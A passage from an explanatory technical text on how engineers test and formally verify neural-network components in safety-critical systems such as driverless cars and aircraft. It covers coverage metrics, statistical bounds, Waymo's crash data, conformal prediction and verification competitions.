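Testers of conventional software also face large numbers of possible inputs, but they can group them. If a hand-written rule triggers braking above 10 km/h, a test at 50 km/h is good evidence about 51 km/h. A trained network has no such written boundaries. The National Academies point out that safety then depends on a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Engineers can't assume this, because the animal detector might find a moose at 40 and 60 metres but miss it at 50.

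Tests can also estimate how often a component fails. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a trained model f as

P(failure) = Σ 1(f(x) is wrong) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is how often x occurs in use, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic, and chance enters only through which inputs turn up. If the animal detector misses every moose seen from behind, its miss rate is 2% on roads where 2% of moose appear that way and 10% on roads where 10% do. A measured failure rate therefore describes a component in a particular use, and a team that moves the component to other roads has to measure again.

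### Choosing the tests

To estimate the failure probability, engineers have to sample from expected use, for example by recording drives on randomly chosen roads and at random times. Pai describes an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to cause a missed warning in at most two in 10,000 flights. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and other software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Testers should not treat the images as independent chances to detect the sign, because a network that misses a dirty sign in one image will probably miss it in the next.

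Random sampling produces few examples of rare conditions. Only 100 of the animal detector's million scenes contained a large animal, and perhaps two or three of those were set on a snowy night. Engineers can fill such gaps by listing the conditions that matter and testing combinations of them. Three conditions with three values each give 27 combinations, but the nine tests below cover every pair of values at least once, such as snow with dusk or rain with a running animal.

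| | Clear | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Animal side-on | Animal facing the car | Animal running |
| Dusk | Animal facing the car | Animal running | Animal side-on |
| Night | Animal running | Animal side-on | Animal facing the car |

The reduction in tests grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover all the pairs. This works if most faults depend on only one or two conditions, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a finding that combinations of a few parameters can reveal faults very effectively. But none of the nine tests shows a moose facing the car on a rainy night, so they would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. Each combination also needs many images, since a network may get a single image right by luck.

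The National Academies recommend a similar approach on a larger scale. Engineers divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios and measure the error rate in each. A separate verification team draws up its own requirements for the test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, their agreement is evidence that the requirements are sound. The evidence is weaker if all the teams have the same blind spot, as teams in Sweden might if they all left kangaroos out of the catalogue.

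### Searching a simulator for failures

Instead of choosing all the tests in advance, engineers can let a program look for scenes in which the system fails. The search uses the kind of margin described earlier, such as a car's distance from an animal minus the required 2 metres. It runs as follows:

1. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula and sets a range for each input, such as the car's speed, the animal's starting point and the density of fog.
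2. The program picks a value for each input within its range.
3. The simulator plays the scene and records what the car does.
4. The program calculates the smallest margin during the scene. If it is negative, the car has broken the requirement, and the program reports the scene and stops.
5. Otherwise an optimiser changes some of the values, favouring changes that reduce the margin.
6. The program returns to step 3 and continues until it finds a violation or has used up its allotted number of simulations.

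The car might stop 5 metres from the moose in the first scene, for a margin of 3 metres. Adding fog might reduce the margin to 1 metre, and moving the moose behind a parked lorry might reduce it to −0.5 metres. Simulated annealing, a common optimiser, sometimes accepts a change that increases the margin, so that the search doesn't get stuck near a scene that is difficult but safe.

The search is designed to find failures, so its results do not measure how often the car fails. Finding a violation in 24 out of 30 attempts does not mean that the car fails 80% of the time, since the scenes found may be very rare. A search that finds no violations is also hard to interpret.

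Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether this standard technique works as well for learned controllers. They used models of a fuel control system, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each in two versions, one with a conventional controller and one with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). A search tool called S-TaLiRo then looked for violations of eight requirements, with 30 searches for each requirement and up to 300 simulations per search.

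The tool made the conventional versions violate seven of the eight requirements and the learned versions violate five, though a table in the same paper gives eight and six. On average, 26 of the 30 searches succeeded against the conventional versions and 18 against the learned ones. For the condenser, every search against the conventional version succeeded, in 0.2 seconds on average. Between 24 and 29 searches succeeded against the four learned versions of its controller, which were trained with different algorithms, and these searches took 74 seconds on average.

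Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers need adapted verification methods. Their count of broken requirements doesn't establish this, because the learned controllers may have had fewer faults. The condenser results are better evidence, since every version had a fault and the tool took about 370 times as long to find it in the learned ones. But the faults in those versions may have been rarer, or each simulation may have taken longer with a neural network in it. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same known faults in both versions and counting the simulations needed to find them.

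### Neuron coverage

Engineers also need to know when they have tested enough. For hand-written programs they use code coverage, but a single photograph can exercise all of a network's code. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test) / (all neurons).

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, in which one input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 but only one (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. Measured coverage therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which has no obvious correct value.

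Neuron coverage varies from one set of tests to another. Pei and colleagues ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through three networks and covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the many refinements proposed since then. Some count combinations of neurons within a layer, and others follow paths through several layers.

Engineers could use such a measure to decide when to stop testing only if tests with higher coverage also found more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this with 2,095 test sets for eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They modified standard programs for producing adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer) so that the programs also raised neuron coverage. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive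 relation between coverage and the number of wrong answers found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

Other studies had already raised doubts about coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for adversarial examples, not from coverage itself. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of the faults a test set will reveal.

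In contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that test sets covering more "critical pathways" through a network also had higher failure rates in every model examined. However, the method is designed to link neurons to failed tests, so its success suggests that some parts of a network are more closely connected with errors than others. Overall neuron coverage could still be uninformative.

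The newest experiment, reported in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), started with 5,000 texts that a language model had classified correctly. It added either altered texts that the model got wrong or similarly altered texts that it still got right. Both additions raised coverage, and the wrongly classified texts raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more. Coverage was therefore responding almost entirely to new inputs rather than to errors, which shows why it can seem to work. It did usually rise when the tests became more varied, so it may help a team notice that its tests are too alike.

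Researchers also still disagree about how to measure coverage well. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading newer criterion, which measures how widely neuron outputs spread. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set covers at least as much. The criterion's designers avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10%.

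Kim and colleagues also note that studies of coverage have focused on adversarial examples and paid little attention to other faults, such as mistakes in the training code. No comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists, so they recommend planting artificial faults in the meantime. High neuron coverage is not evidence that a network has few faults, and nobody has yet shown that any of the newer measures reliably tracks the faults developers make.

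### The rule of three

Statistics offers a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the inside of the network. Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

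p ≈ 3/n.

If the animal detector finds the moose in all of 300 independent scenes, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of moose in such scenes, because a detector with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finding every one. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of scenes, so a team that expects one miss would need about 470 scenes to show the same 1% limit. The aircraft system, with its limit of two missed warnings in 10,000 flights, would need about 15,000 flights without a missed warning.

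The trials have to be independent and typical of real use. Three hundred frames from a film of one moose amount to little more than a single trial. If the team retrains the detector to correct a miss, the same 300 scenes no longer count as a fresh sample, because the team has adjusted the detector to them.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

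That is the most favourable case, because even a safe fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate.

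*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate a low death rate before cars go on sale.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Ten years later, one company, the driverless taxi operator Waymo, has driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. Readers can calculate the number of crashes from the rates and differences it publishes.

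| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's count of serious injuries and deaths is only three, but even allowing for random variation in that count, the reduction would be at least about 85%. The figure for all injuries depends partly on Waymo's assumption that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

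Waymo did this analysis itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although their rate was higher in Austin. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a longer period and exclude crashes in which nobody was hurt.

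Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more cases but no separate death rate. Even if there had been no deaths, the rule of three would show only that the cars were about as safe as human drivers in this respect.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. The rule assumes that every trial tests the same component, but the miles accumulated over several years. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total through March as over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. If Waymo had installed a new version on 1 April and nobody had died since, the upper bound for that version would be six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Engineers can argue that most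 of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but they need evidence about the change to support this.

The results also apply only to the roads Waymo has chosen. Quartz reports that analysts have noted that Waymo uses pre-mapped urban roads, and the human figures for comparison leave out freeways. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco, so a different mix of cities would change the overall figure. The 271 million miles driven in these five places also provide hardly any evidence about driving on dark country roads where moose may cross.

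Waymo's data show that a driving system with learned components can have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the places where it operates. They do not show how well any single component works, because good planning or a second sensor may compensate for a poor detector. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its software is ready for release. Kalra and Paddock asked how a company could demonstrate safety before selling its cars, but most of the miles in Waymo's data were driven after it had begun carrying passengers.

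### From the simulator to the road

Simulating 275 million miles costs much less than driving them. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) notes that car makers commonly use detailed simulation to reduce the cost of testing. But the rule of three then bounds only the failure rate in the simulator, where fur, headlight glare and wet brakes may behave differently than they do on the road. The National Academies warn of a similar problem in training, where a network trained on simulated data may perform worse on real data, which they call "sim-to-real shift".

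Engineers who search for failures can live with this difference, because they can stage each failure on a proving ground and see whether it happens there too. The difference matters much more when the simulated car passes. A real failure happens either in a scene that also fails in the simulator or in one that passes there, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass and real failure).

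More simulated miles can reduce the first term on the right, but only real tests can reduce the second. A team can measure the second term by running the same scenes in simulation and with a real car. In an invented example, the team randomly picks 100 scenes that the simulated car passed and stages them with a moose dummy, and the real car passes them all. The team also stages 20 scenes that the simulated car failed, and the real car fails 14 of them.

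The six failures that didn't recur show that the simulator is sometimes too pessimistic, which wastes engineers' time but isn't dangerous. By the rule of three, the 100 passes show that up to 3% of simulated passes could still be failures on the proving ground. Running more simulations would not improve this bound. To show that the car fails in fewer than one scene in 10,000, the team has to stage about 30,000 scenes on the proving ground or find another reason to trust the simulator, for example by checking its camera and brake models separately. Proving-ground tests also only approximate real roads, since a dummy doesn't reproduce sudden movements such as leaping out of a ditch.

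This may explain why the engineers Song's team interviewed used a series of test environments and still doubted how well each one matched real driving. Simulation works well for finding failures and comparing software versions, but it is much weaker evidence that failures are rare.

### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far give one failure rate for a whole set of inputs. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to the component's answers by replacing each one with a set of possible answers. It chooses the sets so that a stated share of them, such as 95%, contain the correct answer.

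The method needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that the developers did not use for training. With 999 calibration images, it works like this:

1. For each image, calculate an error value, which is 1 minus the score that the network gave to the correct answer. If an image shows a moose and the network gives "animal" a score of 0.93, the error value is 0.07.
2. Sort the 999 error values and take the 950th smallest as the limit.
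3. For a new image, include every answer whose error value would be no higher than the limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error value is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the correct answer. The 95% guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network will often produce sets that contain both "animal" and "no animal". A car could respond to such a set by slowing down until the camera has a better view.

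The guarantee is an average over all images, so when animals are rare it can hold even if the component misses many of them. A single accuracy figure has the same problem. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately on animal images, so that the 95% applies to those images alone. This requires enough labelled animal images, and 95% is still far too low for a component that has to detect a moose without help.

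The guarantee also depends on future images resembling the calibration images. The National Academies note that calibrating a component's uncertainty takes comparatively little data, but that the data must match what the component will encounter in use as closely as possible. The guarantee doesn't apply at night if the calibration images were taken in daylight, or to kangaroos if the detector was calibrated on moose. Some methods adjust the calibration during operation to follow such changes, but they generally require feedback on which answers were correct, and a car that has driven past an undetected moose may never get it.

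## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Tests leave most inputs untried, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set. Neural network verification starts from a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a property P of the outputs. The verification program, or verifier, has to prove that

P(f(x)) is true for every x in X

or find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates P. For the animal detector, X might contain all images whose pixels lie within 0.02 of those in one moose photograph, and P might require the score for "large animal" to stay above 0.5.

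A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each network as having 300 neurons, five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs for the possible advisories. Here X can be a type of encounter, written as a range for each input, and P can be a limit on what the network may advise.

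A verifier is sound if it never reports a false statement as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain the usual trade-off in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*: complete methods give precise answers but become very slow on large networks, while sound but incomplete methods scale better but sometimes raise false alarms.

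### Why the problem is hard

Most neurons apply the function max(0, z), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). When z is negative, the neuron is off and outputs 0, and when z is positive, it is on and outputs z. If an engineer fixed every neuron as on or off, the network would become a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard technique, would quickly find its largest output. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits. Most of these can never occur, but finding which ones can is part of the problem.

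The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) credits this result to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier.

One way to see the difficulty is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, the player chooses "true" (1) or "false" (0) for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "p or q or not r", a network can contain the neuron

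ReLU(r − p − q).

Its output is 1 for the only choice that breaks the clause (p = 0, q = 0, r = 1) and 0 for all the others. If the outputs for all clauses add up to 0, the puzzle is solved. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can also calculate p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and add up the results for all variables. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether both totals can be 0 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

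This result concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Three ways to bound an output

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and calculates

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b).

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bounding is the method that needs the least computation. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because it treats the two neurons separately. They cannot both output 2, since a + b reaches 2 only if b is 1, while a − b reaches 2 only if b is −1.

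Linear relaxation retains this connection. It replaces the bent ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b's cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The new bound still doesn't prove the requirement, but it doesn't refute it either, because relaxation is sound but incomplete.

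Splitting removes the remaining error by treating each on-off combination separately.

| a + b | a − b | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2a | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | a + b | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | a − b | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2, and the requirement holds. This bound is exact, since a = 1 and b = 0 give y = 2. If the engineer had required y to stay below 1.5, the same values of a and b would have been a counterexample.

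### Branch and bound

Splitting every neuron is hopeless in a large network, so the leading tools split only where relaxation isn't good enough. This combination is called branch and bound:

1. A quick search looks for a counterexample, usually by changing the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
2. If the search fails, the tool bounds the output by relaxation. If the bound proves the property, the tool stops.
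3. Otherwise it picks a neuron that could be either on or off and creates one subproblem for each case.
4. It bounds each subproblem, discards those in which the property holds, and splits the others again.
5. It continues until no subproblem remains, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the example, the tool might split on the sign of a + b first. If a + b is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and relaxing the second gives y ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this branch needs no further work. If a + b is positive, relaxation still gives only y ≤ 3, so the tool also splits on the sign of a − b and obtains y ≤ 2 in both cases. It has then examined three final cases instead of four. In a network with thousands of neurons, discarding one branch early can save a very large number of cases.

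A verifier does not need to split a neuron into separate cases if the neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the input set X. A network is therefore much easier to verify over a small input set than a large one, because fewer neurons have inputs that can change sign.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool, runs these calculations in parallel on graphics processors. It also improves the relaxation itself. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU function, and the tool adjusts such slopes by small steps, much as training adjusts weights, until the final bound is as tight as it can make it. The β refers to a technique for including the conditions that earlier splits have added.

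For smaller networks the tool can instead pass the problem to a general optimiser, which represents each neuron's state by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Tran and Xiang give the standard encoding. If r is the neuron's output and M is a number larger than any value that can occur, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ z + Mδ, r ≤ M(1 − δ).

Setting δ to 0 forces r to equal z, and setting it to 1 forces r to equal 0. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses a method from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of on-off choices leads to a contradiction, it adds a rule against trying that combination again.

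### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. That year's competition had 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

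A benchmark is a group of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns 0.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for a counterexample and then tries relaxation without any splitting, still solved 46%.

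Vibecheck, which came second, is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It gave no incorrect answers on the regular benchmarks.

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Task | Weights in the largest network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
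|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Road-sign recognition | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

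Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu problems. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet16 but fewer than two-thirds of those for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. This is partly because some VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change, while the transformer problems let every pixel change slightly. Transformers also contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excludes every problem that a simple relaxation could solve.

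No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Two of the three networks had classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that altered the classification in 36 of 45 cases. High test accuracy is evidently a poor indicator of robustness to such changes.

The benchmark closest to the animal detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds for an image if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images.

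The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from the tiny safeNLP networks, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. On a benchmark that deliberately included problems still unsolved after 1,000 seconds, the share was 63%. Participants also propose the benchmarks and vote on them, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular ones. The results are good evidence about which tools are better, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how likely a verifier is to solve a new problem from industry.

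### Networks that steer physical systems

A proof about a single output is of limited use for a network that controls a vehicle, because each command changes the situation in which the network has to choose the next one. The proof has to include the physics as well. Tools do this by calculating with sets of states:

1. Start with all the positions and speeds that the system might have.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give for any of these states.
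3. Use the equations of motion to bound every state that the system could reach before the next command.
4. Take the resulting set as the new starting point and repeat.

If none of the computed sets of possible states contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. The main difficulty is that each step slightly overestimates the set, and the overestimates accumulate. A set can grow until it includes unsafe states that the real system would never reach.

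Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for this task, with four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. One benchmark is a cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. The car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The network gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, the gap must remain at least

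10 + 1.4 · v metres,

where v is the car's own speed, so the required gap is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. All four tools proved this for every combination of starting values, in 3.2 seconds or less.

Other systems were harder. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof, and a dash means that it reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
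| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 227 s (reduced) | Not proved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | – | Not proved | – |

The cart must balance its pole through 500 commands, one every 0.02 seconds, so errors have time to build up. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original combinations (0.4⁴ = 0.026). JuliaReach solved the spacecraft problem with half the range of starting speeds, but the full problem remained unsolved for another year.

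These methods also find real faults. One benchmark is an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid near collisions. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system prevents a near collision when the aircraft is initially descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second, but fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it works only at 19.5.

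Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become considerably faster. Each controller has at most about a thousand neurons. The controllers receive positions and speeds directly instead of using a camera, so the proofs don't cover the possibility that a sensor fails to detect the car ahead.

### How large a network can be

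Dolcetti and colleagues object that verified models are not the ones people use. They put the competition's networks at up to a few million weights and contrast them with language models that have hundreds of billions. VGGNet16, with 138 million weights, narrows this gap only a little.

They also answer the objection that verification takes too long. It may take days, but a team needs to do it only once for each version of a model. Graphics processors speed it up, and incremental methods can reuse parts of an old proof after an update. The first answer is weak for teams that retrain every week. Whether the verifier reaches a result at all matters more than how long it takes.

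Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the error over a whole neighbourhood of each example, rather than the error on the example alone, so that relaxation later gives tight results. In the obstacle benchmark, a related form of training with sets of states reduced CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

Training image classifiers to be robust can greatly reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier confirmed 66.0% as both correct and robust. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Misclassifying more than four photographs in ten would make a network a poor animal detector, even if its answers were proved robust.

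The limits of the verifier can also distort comparisons between networks. A wider version of the first network had a lower confirmed share, 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all those images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

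### What a proved property means

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which guarantees only that similar images get the same answer. The permitted changes can be extremely small. One competition benchmark tests whether a robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. In the benchmark's example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera shakes. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

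A counterexample can be equally hard to interpret. In safeNLP, one network turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a second network classifies the list. The designers reword a sentence in many ways and take the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

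Researchers have responded to this problem in two ways. Some choose components whose inputs have a physical meaning, so that an aircraft engineer can understand and use the results. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. The properties to be checked include robustness, rules of the form "if the readings lie in these ranges, the estimate must lie in that range", and requirements that the estimate move in the right direction when a reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

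Other researchers place an image generator in front of the network. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the generator turns the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image, which the controller uses to steer. The verifier treats the generator and controller as one network, so engineers can state X in terms of positions and headings instead of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in the benchmark. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to snow on a taxiway if the generator has never learned to generate it.

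A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can also express properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network, but engineers still have to know which properties matter. To prove a property about kangaroos, the animal detector's developers would need a set X that contains all images of kangaroos, and no tool can supply that set.

### The proved model and the running system

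Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. On a computer, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two are added first. A network performs millions of such additions, and different processors may carry them out in different orders. If a score lies very close to the threshold, the network in the car can therefore give a different answer from the one the engineers verified.

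The competition has also had this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions slightly, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within X and ran it on one fixed version of standard software. This makes the judgements repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software. Tools can address this by including rounding errors in the bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on ordinary processors.

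Larger differences arise when engineers compress a network for a small device by storing its weights with fewer digits. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that proves a limit on how far the compressed network's outputs can differ from the original's. Suppose a proof shows that the original detector scores "animal" at least 0.05 higher than "no animal" throughout X. If compression changes each score by at most 0.02, "animal" still leads by at least 0.01, so the conclusion also holds for the compressed detector.

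Memory faults can also change a weight after installation. Newcomb and Ochoa cite work by Samadi and colleagues, who simulated flipped bits in stored weights and used a verifier to find which safety properties then failed. Engineers can use such results to decide which weights need extra protection.

A verification result also depends on the timing assumed for the controller. In the ARCH comparison, three tools modelled a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second and keeps it there. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled continuous updates and found a violation. Each result is correct for its own timing, but only the one whose timing matches the real controller applies to it.

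### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. A wrong counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that it doesn't violate the property being checked, but a false proof is dangerous because it may persuade engineers to stop looking for a fault that exists.

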